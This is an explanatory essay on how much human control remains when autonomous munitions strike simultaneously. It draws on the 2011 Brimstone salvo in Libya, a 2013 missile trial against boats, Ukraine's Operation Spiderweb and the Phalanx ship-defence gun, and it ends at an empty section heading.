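# Human control of simultaneous strikes by autonomous munitions

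## What it means to direct a salvo

A guided munition is a missile, bomb or one-way attack drone that steers itself to its target, or that a person steers there. A salvo is a group of these weapons fired together or within seconds of one another. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of an attack a person must decide and how much a machine may do alone. In November 2026 they gave their experts in Geneva another two years to work on the question, Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Salvos make the question harder because one person's decision launches many weapons.

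In September 2011 British Tornado aircraft fired about two dozen Brimstone anti-tank missiles in one salvo at armoured vehicles in Libya. Until then, according to the British government's news release *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), crews had fired the missile in combat one at a time, with laser guidance. This time radar guided each missile to a separate target. When two dozen missiles are in the air at once, what is the person who fired them still deciding?

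A person who directs a salvo of autonomous munitions does not steer them. Dividing a strike into six steps shows what else the person no longer does and what remains. A person or a machine has to find the targets, identify them, assign weapons to them, time the arrivals, approve the attack, and stop it if circumstances change. With one laser-guided missile and one target, a person takes part in every step.

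### One missile, one target

In laser guidance, a person keeps a laser spot on the target and the munition flies to it. The seeker, the sensor in the munition's nose, only has to follow that spot. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), its policy on partly or fully autonomous weapons, does not apply to laser-guided munitions because it classes them as "manually guided by the operator".

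Often a surveillance aircraft, troops on the ground or an intelligence staff first reports a vehicle, and the crew then finds it on its own camera. Identifying the target takes two judgements that are easily confused. The first is that the vehicle is a tank, which is a judgement about its shape. The second is that it is an enemy tank, still in use, with no family sheltering behind it, which requires some understanding of what is happening around it. The law of war depends on the second judgement because, as Anews summarises it, armed forces must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

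Assignment and timing are hardly separate steps. Putting the spot on the tank assigns the missile to it. The crew may wait for a lorry to pass before firing, but they have little else to time, because the missile's arrival depends only on when it is launched and how long it flies, and no other weapon has to be coordinated with it.

Approval is a decision to attack this object now, made by someone with the authority to do so, perhaps the crew or a commander on the radio. A laser-guided shot is unusual because the person aiming the laser continues to guide the missile after approval and can divert it until shortly before impact. If a bus turns into the road, he can move the laser spot to empty ground and the missile will follow.

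A fire-and-forget munition, at least in its basic form, removes that possibility because it needs no human input after launch. Its own seeker finds or holds the target. The Department of Defense still classes many such weapons as "semi-autonomous", meaning they are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This includes weapons whose seeker first picks up the target in flight, provided that crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The operator is therefore aiming the search, and the quality of the selection depends on where and when the search begins and on whether anything else has moved into view by then.

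The Department of Defense also allows the operator to select a group of targets. "A particular formation of enemy tanks" qualifies as a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model do not. After the operator chooses the group, the weapon may track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, determine when to fire, and home in, and still count as semi-autonomous. Of the six steps, the operator must therefore perform little in person beyond the approval, which includes the choice of group.

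Even stopping an attack can be left to the machine. The Department requires systems to complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A system that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues. A limit set in advance can therefore partly replace an operator's control of the laser, but only in situations that someone foresaw.

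### Three meanings of "precision"

The British news release uses the word "precision" for the strikes in its headline and for the missile's warhead further down. Both uses are normal, but the word covers at least three things: hitting the chosen point, arriving at the chosen moment, and hitting the right object. A weapon can do one of these and fail at another.

Suppose a crew wants to destroy an ammunition lorry parked in a village street. A missile that lands within a metre of the parking place just after the lorry has driven off has hit the right point too late. Another missile may arrive on time and hit the parked vehicle squarely, but the vehicle turns out to be a baker's van, which is the wrong object. If the lorry moves and the seeker follows it, the missile hits the right object some way from where the crew last saw it.

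In a laser-guided shot, the missile hits the point, while a person is responsible for the choice of object and watches it until impact. In a salvo of fire-and-forget missiles, the seekers have to tell one object from another as well as reach it. Each missile's arrival also has to be timed relative to the others if the attacker wants simultaneous strikes.

Major General Nick Pope, who spoke for the Chief of the Defence Staff in 2011, credited Brimstone's earlier laser-guided shots with "exceptionally accurate results". Those results show how well the missile reaches a point that a person has marked, but they are not evidence of how often a radar seeker picks the right vehicle on its own.

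### Salvo, shared rule, swarm

In a simple salvo, munitions are fired together but do not cooperate. Each goes to the target someone assigned it before launch, or to whatever its own seeker finds, regardless of where the others go. If each seeker searches independently, several missiles may well attack the same conspicuous tank while the one beside it survives.

A rule that all the weapons share can reduce the waste. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), the first Brimstone missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next-highest, and so on. Weapons can follow such a rule without exchanging data in flight, and nothing in the British government's account suggests that the missiles over Libya exchanged any.

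The Russian V2U attack drone is harder to classify because the drones in a group react to one another, but do so by sight. Each has wings of a different colour, so that a red one, for example, takes the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it attacks the first drone's target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same.

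A swarm is a group of munitions or drones that adjust to one another's actions, usually by exchanging data. Nemyx, a software product of the American company Auterion, is meant to make drones work this way. In an Economist article republished by The Straits Times, Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says that drones with Nemyx communicate so that they can attack targets in priority order, and that when one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Meier is describing his own company's product, but his account shows what the data exchange is for.

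Other sources define a swarm differently. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, bases swarm behaviour on local rules. It also notes that swarming, in which several units converge on a target from different directions, was a military tactic long before robots. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, uses coordination as the test because a wolf pack differs from a group of wolves. The Australian defence glossary, as quoted in the Australian Army's *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, requires a "large mass" of autonomous systems. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, proposes starting from what an observer sees and leaving the inner workings to sub-categories.

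An air-defence crew under attack may reasonably judge a swarm by its outward behaviour, because twenty drones coming from all sides pose the same problem whether or not they communicate by radio. The person who launched them needs a different test, because what he can know about the attack depends on how the weapons select their targets. If he gave each missile its own target before launch, he can know the whole plan. If the missiles follow a shared rule, he can know the rule and predict the result as far as he can predict what the seekers will detect. If the drones exchange data and reassign targets in flight, the result also depends on which drones survive and which messages get through. Size matters much less, since even three drones are a swarm if they reassign targets among themselves, while three hundred with a pilot each are not.

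### In the loop, on the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from the image of a decision loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack before it happens, and on the loop if they can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Similarly, a bank customer is in the loop when they must enter a code to approve each transfer, and on the loop when their gas bill is paid automatically each month unless they cancel the payment.

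Supervisory control is a broader term. A person sets goals, watches, and steps in from time to time while automation does the rest, as an account owner might set up regular payments and a spending limit, then check the statement each week. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard that requires people to understand, decide on and answer for the use of force, not merely press a button. Someone who confirms forty payment requests without reading them is in the loop for each one, but few people would say that person controls the money.

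Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the loop terms to the American categories. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" is closest to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The match is loose, and one drone can fit both terms. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. The human's role depends at least as much on how people use a weapon as on how engineers built it.

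Contrary to another common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of revising the policy, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a human in the loop is a requirement "that doesn’t even exist". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

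Requiring a person "in the loop" to approve each attack raises a further difficulty when many missiles are fired together, because it is unclear what counts as one attack. If a commander approves a strike on a column of tanks and two dozen missiles carry it out, he has approved either one attack or twenty-four, depending on how attacks are counted. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations' expert group on the subject, leaves the same ambiguity. It provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons" combined with other technology into a whole that can recognise, choose and attack a target without human intervention. On a natural reading, a whole salvo could be one system.

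### Two claims

The claim that people cannot coordinate simultaneous strikes weapon by weapon needs a different kind of support from the claim that human control is therefore lost.

The claim that people cannot coordinate the weapons one by one is about time and attention. Someone would have to choose a target, set a time and give approval for each of two dozen missiles, all within the seconds the situation allows. Researchers can measure whether people can do this, and for how many missiles.

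The conclusion that control is lost depends on a further premise, that controlling a strike means directing every weapon in it. Stated this baldly, the premise looks wrong, because an artillery officer steers none of his shells and nobody concludes that the barrage was outside human control.

A stronger premise for the critic is that control requires a person to know what his weapons will strike and to be able to limit it. According to Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) highlights that the expert group's draft would ban the use of such systems where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

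A commander may not know which target a weapon will strike in either of two senses. He may not know which missile will hit which tank in a column, which matters very little if every vehicle in the column is a lawful target. Or he may not know which objects the missiles will hit at all, which is more serious. When he fires a salvo under a shared rule, he does not know how missiles and targets will be paired, almost by design. Whether he knows which objects will be hit depends on how well people found and identified the group, how well the seekers tell objects apart, and what enters the target area (the bounded area in which the munitions may search and attack) after launch.

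One kind of ignorance can turn into the other during the flight. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. American policy does not settle whether the drones may then hunt individual tanks across the area on the assumption that they belonged to the formation. The article suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the choice of the formation as a target.

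Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accept that people will direct machines less closely and deny that this is a loss. They regard meaningful human control as a limiting idea that presumes micro-management. They want the human to command instead, as officers in many Western armies do when they state an intent, set the acceptable risk and leave the execution to subordinates. The proposal is attractive, but it draws heavily on trust between people, and a subordinate can understand an order and answer for how he carried it out. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of this style of command. Their proposal describes what a person might do instead of steering each weapon, but it leaves open whether that is enough.

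Human control would not be secure even if people turned out to be faster than expected, either. An operator who could approve two dozen missiles one at a time, taking a second for each, would be in the loop for every missile but might not understand any of the attacks.

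## The Brimstone strike near Sebha in September 2011

At dawn on 15 September 2011, Royal Air Force Tornados flew from southern Italy to Sebha, a desert town some 400 miles south of Tripoli where Muammar Gaddafi's troops were still fighting. The aircraft were part of a NATO campaign to protect Libyan civilians, and the troops were reportedly shelling people in the town. NATO had also located a large concentration of armoured vehicles. The Tornados fired Brimstone's first combat salvo at these vehicles, according to Major General Pope in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, published the next day. Pope did not say whether the same vehicles had done the shelling.

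NATO knew of armour around Sebha before that morning. In its daily update for 12 September, NATO (2011) listed six tanks and two armoured fighting vehicles among its hits near the town. The next day, Tornado crews on patrol found more dug-in armoured vehicles and destroyed three, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF Tornados destroy former regime vehicles in Libya* (2011). The ministry said that on 14 September Tornados fired Storm Shadow cruise missiles at targets in and around Sebha, including a military vehicle depot.

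The accounts differ on how far people had planned the attack of the 15th. Pope described an armed reconnaissance mission, in which crews patrol an area and look for targets. The attack looks more like a planned strike in *Vital Role for British Airpower over Libya* (2011), an article from the aviation news service AIN, which says that commanders approved a "tank park" near the town as a target and that two Tornados each fired twelve missiles into the compound. This matters because commanders who approve a target in advance may have time to study it, while a crew on patrol has to judge whatever it finds.

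The choice of missile favours AIN's version. Lake reports in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that the crews fired the original Brimstone, which has only a radar seeker. Crews expecting the usual scattered targets would have wanted the newer type with a laser seeker, so somebody had probably decided before take-off that the target would be massed armour.

According to Lake, the crews fired 24 missiles. The leading Tornado fired six, the second fired all twelve of its own, and the leader then fired its remaining six. The defence website Think Defence quotes an account that gives 22, again with twelve from one aircraft. Either number fits Pope's "some two-dozen". If Lake's sequence is right, the salvo came in three bursts, and the crews could have held back their remaining missiles after the first or the second. But none of the accounts gives the length of the pauses, and a few seconds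 would have been too short to learn anything from the first impacts.

The Ministry of Defence had already used the phrase "co-ordinated missile strike" in March 2011, for two smaller attacks that are easy to confuse with this one. The Ministry's *RAF Tornados attack Libyan armoured vehicles* (2011) records that Tornados fired "a number of" Brimstones on the night of 24 March at vehicles threatening Ajdabiya. The next afternoon they destroyed three vehicles in Misurata and either two or three more in Ajdabiya; the Ministry's *Brimstone missiles destroy armoured vehicles in Libya* (2011) gives both figures for Ajdabiya. If, as Pope said, crews had fired Brimstone in combat only one at a time and with laser guidance before September, then people coordinated the March attacks and marked every target.

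### Marking a target and searching for one

Besides laser guidance, Brimstone has a radar mode with two forms, which the missile database of CSIS, an American think tank, calls direct and indirect. In the direct form, the crew selects a target with the aircraft's sights before releasing the missile. In the indirect form, the crew may not be able to see the target. The crew gives the missile an area to search, and the seeker starts searching for a vehicle only after the missile reaches that area.

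The radar can do this because it uses waves a few millimetres long, which give a much more detailed picture than ordinary radar. Software in the missile compares that picture with a stored library of targets. According to Think Defence, the software can tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and reject objects that do not match what the crew specified. With the newer dual-mode missile, a person can also mark a fast-moving vehicle with a laser, and the radar takes over if the laser spot becomes hard to keep on it.

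Neither Pope nor AIN specifies which form of the radar mode the crews used near Sebha. An area search is much more likely, because one aircraft fired twelve missiles together into a compound, and selecting twelve vehicles one at a time would have been awkward.

### Why the RAF added a laser, and why these crews did without it

Brimstone was originally designed to work without guidance from a crew. Its planners expected to face columns of Soviet tanks under heavy air defence, where a crew that stayed to hold a laser on each target risked being shot down. Think Defence reports that the RAF, in its early analysis, expected a war to be over before it could train new crews or take delivery of new aircraft. Because the missile searched for targets itself, the aircraft could fire from a distance and turn away. When the maker suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, the ministry did not take it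 up.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, which made the radar-only Brimstone unusable there. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same on the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

In 2007 the RAF therefore issued an urgent operational requirement, a fast-track request for equipment needed in a current war. Lake summarises it as a call for a precise weapon with a man in the loop and little effect on bystanders. MBDA, the European company that makes Brimstone, added a laser seeker to existing missiles, and the converted version entered service in December 2008. According to Think Defence, a crew used one in July 2011 to destroy a tank sheltering in an alleyway in a Libyan town, without damaging the buildings on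 either side.

Pope said the crews near Sebha went back to the older mode because so many vehicles were concentrated there. With lasers, two crews would have had to mark some two dozen vehicles more or less one after another, while the survivors drove off. Engineers had also designed the seeker for targets much like a park full of tanks, and it recognises armoured vehicles best.

Supply may also have played a part. According to CSIS, the RAF's stock of dual-mode missiles fell to single figures at one point in the campaign, whereas it had large stocks of the original when the conversion programme began. But none of the accounts gives supply as a reason for the choice.

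The software had not improved at telling a bus from a pickup. If no bus was at risk near Sebha, it was because people had chosen a place without buses, and the safety of the attack depended on how well they knew the compound.

### What people settled before launch

The accounts by Pope, AIN and Lake, together with Think Defence's general description of the missile, suggest the following division of the six steps. Nobody has published the exact settings the crews used.

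| Step | People, before launch | Each missile, after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Located the concentration of vehicles and set the area to search | Detected individual vehicles inside that area |
| Identifying | Judged that the vehicles belonged to Gaddafi's forces and chose armour as the type of target | Compared each object with its stored library |
| Assigning | Chose how many missiles to fire and how they should share out the targets | Settled on one vehicle and on the point to hit |
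| Timing | Chose the moment of launch and the order of the bursts | Arrived when its flight and search were complete |
| Approving | Approved the attack on the compound | No part |
| Stopping | Set limits on the search and the length of the flight | Kept within those limits |

The missiles' software made more choices than the crews could have predicted, but from a small set of options. For example, it selects the point of impact according to the type of vehicle it has recognised.

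Only people could judge which side the tanks belonged to, and military vehicles often changed hands during the war. AIN reports that crews unsure about a target they came across could consult staff at NATO's air operations centre in Italy in real time. Near Sebha, they could have asked about the compound, but hardly about the individual vehicles the missiles would hit, because no one yet knew which those would be.

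The chance to consult also ended at launch. Earlier in the campaign, commanders called off a Storm Shadow attack on Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli just before release, when live television showed that the regime had brought foreign journalists there. Think Defence describes Brimstone in its radar mode as fully autonomous once it leaves the aircraft, and none of the accounts mentions any way to recall it. If journalists had turned up at the tank park a moment after the last burst, the crews apparently could not have stopped the missiles.

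### Seven or eight burning vehicles

Pope reported the day after the strike that seven or eight vehicles had been seen on fire and that the damage assessment was unfinished. He thought the missiles had "most likely" destroyed or badly damaged others too. At most one vehicle was seen on fire for every three missiles.

This does not necessarily mean that two thirds of the missiles failed. An armour-piercing warhead can wreck a vehicle without setting it alight. Some missiles may have hit the same vehicle, although Brimstone has a rule for avoiding that. Others may have missed or found no matching target. Pope inferred the additional losses from the precision of the warhead. That is a reasonable guess given the missile's good record, but it assumes the salvo was precise, so it cannot be used as evidence of the salvo's precision.

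Later accounts are worded more firmly but add no new count. Think Defence writes that eight vehicles were destroyed. A CSIS table, sourced to the Ministry of Defence, gives seven or eight destroyed and no reports of collateral damage. In its update for 15 September, NATO (2011) listed "several" armoured vehicles near Sebha, along with a tank, a rocket launcher and five armed vehicles. That list covers every NATO attack near the town that day, so it cannot be used to determine what the salvo hit.

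The ministry does not seem to have published a final count, and there seems to be no public independent account of civilian or military casualties. Pope did not mention casualties. AIN notes that NATO lacked observers on the ground in Libya and relied partly on surveillance aircraft to make up for this. A burning tank is easier to see from the air than a person killed beside it. The lack of reported civilian harm is at best weak evidence that there was none, because there may have been nobody in a position to report it.

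The strike shows that two crews, four people in all, could send about two dozen missiles into a vehicle park without keeping a laser on any of the vehicles. It cannot prove that the missiles spread out over separate vehicles as intended, and it is even weaker evidence that everything they hit was military.

Defense Media Network gives a success rate of 98 per cent for more than 120 Brimstone missiles in Libya, but crews fired most of the missiles in that campaign with laser guidance, and there is no separate figure for the radar mode. The same article quotes Pope's description of the Sebha salvo as typical of the dual-mode missile's use, although Lake says the missiles fired there were the older kind.

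The RAF had tested that older kind in California in October 2005. It fired 31 missiles, singly or in groups of three or six, at tanks and other armoured vehicles, and 30 hit. According to Think Defence, the pilots had recognised the targets by eye or the crews had designated them with a targeting device. Hitting a designated tank on a test range is much easier than searching an area and deciding what in it is a tank.

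### Three missiles and five boats

MBDA came closer to testing that harder task at sea two years after Libya. Army Recognition's *MBDA’S BRIMSTONE Simultaneously Destroys Multiple Attack Craft In Salvo Firing* (2013) gives the company's own account. On 29 May 2013, off the west coast of Scotland, a single push of a button launched three radar-guided Brimstones in less than a second from a surface platform at five small boats arranged like an attack formation. Each missile found a boat independently, and the three scored direct hits on the three leading boats, 4 to 5 kilometres away.

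One of those boats was travelling at about 20 knots. CSIS also lists only one moving target among the three, so the other two were probably stationary. The company had prepared for the trial in April with one missile and one stationary boat.

For MBDA, the advantage was that nobody had to "laboriously designate each target". The trial supports that claim better than the Libyan strike does, because the number of targets was known and each missile hit a different one. But three shots are very few. If each missile independently had only a 50% chance of hitting, all three would still hit in one trial out of eight.

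All five boats were also targets, so hitting any three would have counted as a success, much as hitting any of the tanks parked near Sebha would have. MBDA mentions no fishing boat or ferry in the area, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the missiles would have avoided hitting one.

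## Why simultaneous strikes leave little time for human decisions

When the first missile hits a column of vehicles, the other drivers learn they are under attack and can leave the road, scatter, or pull in under trees and between houses. An attacker who destroys one vehicle every ten seconds gives them time to do this, so after the first hit the target is no longer the one he studied. If all his weapons land within a few seconds, he hits the column roughly as he found it. This may also be safer for bystanders, since vehicles caught in open desert have no time to shelter in a town.

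Attackers also have a reason to strike simultaneously when the target is defended. If an air-defence gun needs ten seconds to deal with each missile, it can fire at all 24 missiles that arrive ten seconds apart, but at only one if they all arrive within ten seconds. *Phalanx CIWS*, a Defense Industry Daily article on an automatic gun that protects warships, describes the same problem. The gun reaches only a couple of miles, so ships need several layers of defence against a mass of supersonic missiles.

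The faster the other side can respond, the closer together the weapons have to arrive. A tank with its engine running can move within seconds. An empty bomber on an airfield can't move until a crew reaches it and starts the engines, so strikes several minutes apart may work almost as well as simultaneous ones.

### Twenty-four targets at ten seconds each

The time a person needs for each target varies with the target and the equipment. To keep the sums easy, this example assumes that it takes 10 seconds to confirm and mark each of 24 targets, about the number of missiles the Tornado crews had near Sebha. One person would need 240 seconds. Two crews sharing the work would need 120 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) would travel 1.2 kilometres. The last vehicle on their list could be on the far side of a village by the time they reached it.

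Ten seconds is probably an underestimate, because a person has to guide each laser-guided missile until it hits its target. If each missile flies for 20 seconds and one person guides them one after another, the whole attack takes at least eight minutes.

If the attacker launches all 24 missiles together and wants a person to make a separate decision about each target during the 20-second flight, the attack needs 12 people, because each can make two such decisions in that time. If each person also needs an aircraft with its own laser, an attack that two Tornados carried out would take twelve aircraft. A single person deciding on all 24 targets would have 0.8 seconds for each.

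The number of decisions one person can make is the time available divided by the time per decision, rounded down. The number of people needed is the number of targets divided by that figure, rounded up.

| Case | Targets | Time per decision | Time available | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missiles | 24 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 12 |
| Fast missiles, quicker decisions | 24 | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 6 |
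| Fast missiles, few targets | 3 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 |
| Slow drones | 24 | 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 |
| Stationary targets, decisions before launch | 24 | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 1 |

With three targets, the number of boats hit in the 2013 sea trial, two people are enough. With slow drones, one person can approve all 24 targets in the first four minutes of a six-minute flight. How many weapons one person can fly or manage is a separate question. The approvals also become outdated during the flight. A vehicle that the operator approves ten seconds after launch has almost six minutes left to move, and at 10 metres a second it could travel 3.5 kilometres.

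If the targets are stationary, the operator can take the full 240 seconds before launch with no disadvantage unless the surroundings change. For example, civilians could walk up to a parked tank during that time.

The operator can also select the whole formation as one target group, as American policy allows. He then makes one decision for all 24 vehicles instead of 24 separate ones, and can spend four minutes on it if he has that long. However, he no longer examines each vehicle separately, so he could miss a bus in the middle of the column.

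### Radio, satellites and jamming

In practice, the twelve people would also have to talk to each other to agree who takes which target. If they share one radio channel and need two seconds to claim each target, 24 claims take 48 seconds, more than twice the flight time. They could avoid this by assigning each person a stretch of road before launch, but a vehicle that then crosses from one stretch into the next may be targeted by two missiles or none.

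Controlling a distant weapon through a geostationary satellite adds only about half a second of delay, plus any delay in the equipment. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and back down. It makes this trip once to carry a picture from the weapon and again to carry the operator's command. *Restraining the robots* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and the law, acknowledges that people firmly control the violence of American Reaper drones despite the satellite delay, but predicts that the delay will matter more in an all-out war in which the enemy shoots at the drones.

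Improvised links can be much slower. In June 2025, Ukrainian pilots attacked Russian air bases with drones controlled over mobile phone networks, with a signal delay of 2 to 3 seconds, according to *現代のトロイの木馬* ("A Modern Trojan Horse") (Kawamura [川村], 2025), a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In the example with fast missiles, a three-second delay would cut the usable time from 20 seconds to 17. Each person would then have time for only one ten-second decision instead of two, so the number of people needed would rise from 12 to 24. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would also be 30 metres from where the operator saw it.

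Jamming is worse than delay because adding operators does not help if they have no communications link through which to act on their decisions. *Restraining the robots* lists physical attacks on satellites and cyberattacks as further threats to the link. It reports that the Royal Air Force was confident its encrypted links would survive, but suggests that the air force may be biased because it has an interest in keeping its pilots employed.

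Russia and Ukraine have responded to jamming by automating the last part of a drone's flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, traces their growing work on drones with machine vision back to at least mid-2023. Such a drone stores an image of its target and can follow it after losing contact with the operator, even if the target moves. But these drones still relied on a person to tell targets apart, which they could not yet do themselves. This kind of automation takes over the steering but leaves the choice of target to the operator, as long as he makes it before the link fails.

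### One pilot for each drone

If one person cannot manage two dozen weapons, an attacker can use more operators. Ukraine did this on a large scale in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, when the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small drones from lorries near Russian air bases, including bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators, The Insider reports. The pilots flew the drones remotely from outside Russia using live video, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

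The targets in Operation Spiderweb were chosen before the drones took off. Vasyl Malyuk, the head of the SBU, told journalists that each pilot was assigned one specific aircraft on the morning of the attack and given a model of the terrain that showed the buildings and the route. Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the whole operation took one year, six months and nine days. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, the pilots had trained for months, and their commanders had shown them which parts of the aircraft to hit.

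It is less clear how close together the strikes fell. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says in its summary of the operation, *June 1, 2025*, that the drones attacked four airfields "simultaneously" at a predetermined moment. Forces News and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* also describe a simultaneous launch. But Kawamura, drawing on an analysis of SBU video by the Ukrainian website Defense Express, finds that the drones at Belaya air base in Siberia took off one after another, which he attributes to the limited capacity of the local mobile network. In *SSU releases new video from special operation 'Spider Web'*, the SBU points out smoke from aircraft that earlier drones had hit. A source in Ukraine's drone programme, quoted in a CNN report that KVIA also published, thought the pilots had probably hit their targets "one by one".

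These accounts are consistent if the attacks on the different bases began at about the same time but the drones left each lorry one at a time. Nobody seems to have published the intervals between launches. If about thirty drones attacked each base and took off ten seconds apart, the last would have left nearly five minutes after the first.

Such a gap would have ruined an attack on tanks with their crews on board, but it mattered much less against parked bombers. Surprise probably mattered more between bases than within one, because an attack on one airfield would have alerted the others. CSIS adds that the short distance from the lorries to the aircraft let the drones get past the air defences before these could react.

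The pilots also had far more time than the 20 seconds in the worked example. In the Belaya video, the drone took about six minutes to fly some 6 kilometres in a strong crosswind, and Kawamura calculates that its battery would have lasted about nine minutes more. Those nine minutes alone are 27 times as long as the missile flight in the example, and the pilot had only one aircraft to attack. Still, at its average speed the drone would fly about 50 metres during a three-second delay. Kawamura notes that the drones in the published videos descended slowly onto the parked aircraft, like helicopters. Hitting a moving lorry over the same link would have been much harder.

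The drones were partly automated. CSIS describes an autopilot that held each drone steady while it waited for the next command. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an assessment by the British defence intelligence company, cites evidence in the released footage that drones flew along programmed waypoints, after which the pilots probably took manual control. Janes also quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". When such a drone touched its designated target, the warhead went off automatically.

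This could mean that the software only flew the route, or that it also found the aircraft at the end. Kawamura favors the second reading and regards the software as a backup for pilots who faced delay and jamming. CSIS thinks AI probably helped with targeting but found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. No one has published how many drones lost their signal. The pilots of those that did made their last effective decision before the link failed, even though each pilot controlled only one drone.

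The SBU claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared the video with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged. Even if all 22 were hit, that is fewer than one aircraft for every five drones. Either several pilots shared a target or many drones failed to reach theirs, and probably both happened. Satellite images of Dyagilevo air base showed scorched grass but no obvious damage to aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025). A fifth attack, on Ukrainka air base, failed because munitions exploded on the way.

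Having a pilot for every drone also left some questions about the targets unanswered. At the Ivanovo base, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, but The Moscow Times could not confirm that either plane was operational. A pilot can steer a drone accurately onto an aircraft that no longer flies, since he relies mostly on whoever chose the target for information about its condition.

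So people can guide each weapon in a large strike, but this requires as many pilots as weapons. The SBU also chose stationary targets on military airfields and had a year and a half to prepare. An army that finds two dozen tanks driving towards a town has to hit moving targets with little time to prepare.

### The gun that does not wait for approval

Navies faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Phalanx, the American gun that protects warships from missiles, entered service in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* describes how the gun automatically searches for targets, evaluates whether they are threats, tracks them, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed them, and ceases fire.

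According to Defense Industry Daily, the gun has a range of a couple of miles, and the supersonic missiles travel between half a mile and a mile per second. A missile that enters the gun's range therefore reaches the ship in two to four seconds. A person who needs ten seconds to make a decision cannot finish in that time, and neither could any of a hundred people working in parallel. Against a column of tanks, more people can at least make more decisions.

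*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the U.S. Navy, says that engineers created these guns for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". A sailor can press a button within a fraction of a second of seeing a light, but for his approval to mean anything, he must first establish that the object on the radar is a missile and not a friendly aircraft, which takes most of the time. The Economist's *Getting to grips with military robotics* says that people program anti-missile systems in general in advance because the human brain cannot react fast enough.

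People still decide when a Phalanx gun may act by itself. Lieutenant-Colonel Richard Craig, who led research on autonomous systems at the British Army's headquarters, says in *Restraining the robots* that a Phalanx would be in fully autonomous mode only when the threat was high. In his view, meaningful human control consists of switching that mode on and later off. According to manufacturer RTX's page *Last line of defense*, a later version has control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun fires, and an added infrared camera that allows use at sea against helicopters and fast boats. These approach more slowly than a supersonic missile, so operators have time to look.

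Phalanx also acts faster than people can, but it is a weak precedent for attacks on vehicles among civilians because its targets are easier to identify. Phalanx can identify a missile largely by its speed and direction. An object racing towards a warship already under missile attack is very probably another missile, because hardly anything else moves like that. A vehicle on a village road moves like the other vehicles there, whoever is inside, so its movement does little to identify it as a target.

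The ship's crew also cannot postpone the decision, because the missile will hit if the gun does not fire. Someone attacking vehicles can usually wait for a better moment, unless the vehicles are shelling a town, as Gaddafi's troops were reportedly doing at Sebha. And a ship's gun protects the area immediately around the people who switched it on, whereas missiles may search an area their crew cannot see.

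Even under these favourable conditions, the gun can target the wrong object. A Phalanx once fired on a friendly American jet, according to the website National Security Journal.

*Restraining the robots* extends the case for Phalanx to robot sentry guns in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. The need for speed is a poor argument for automatic fire there, because a guard has time to look at a person approaching on foot. If automatic fire is defensible in the zone, it is because hardly any civilians should be there, and that depends on people keeping it empty.

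### The time before launch

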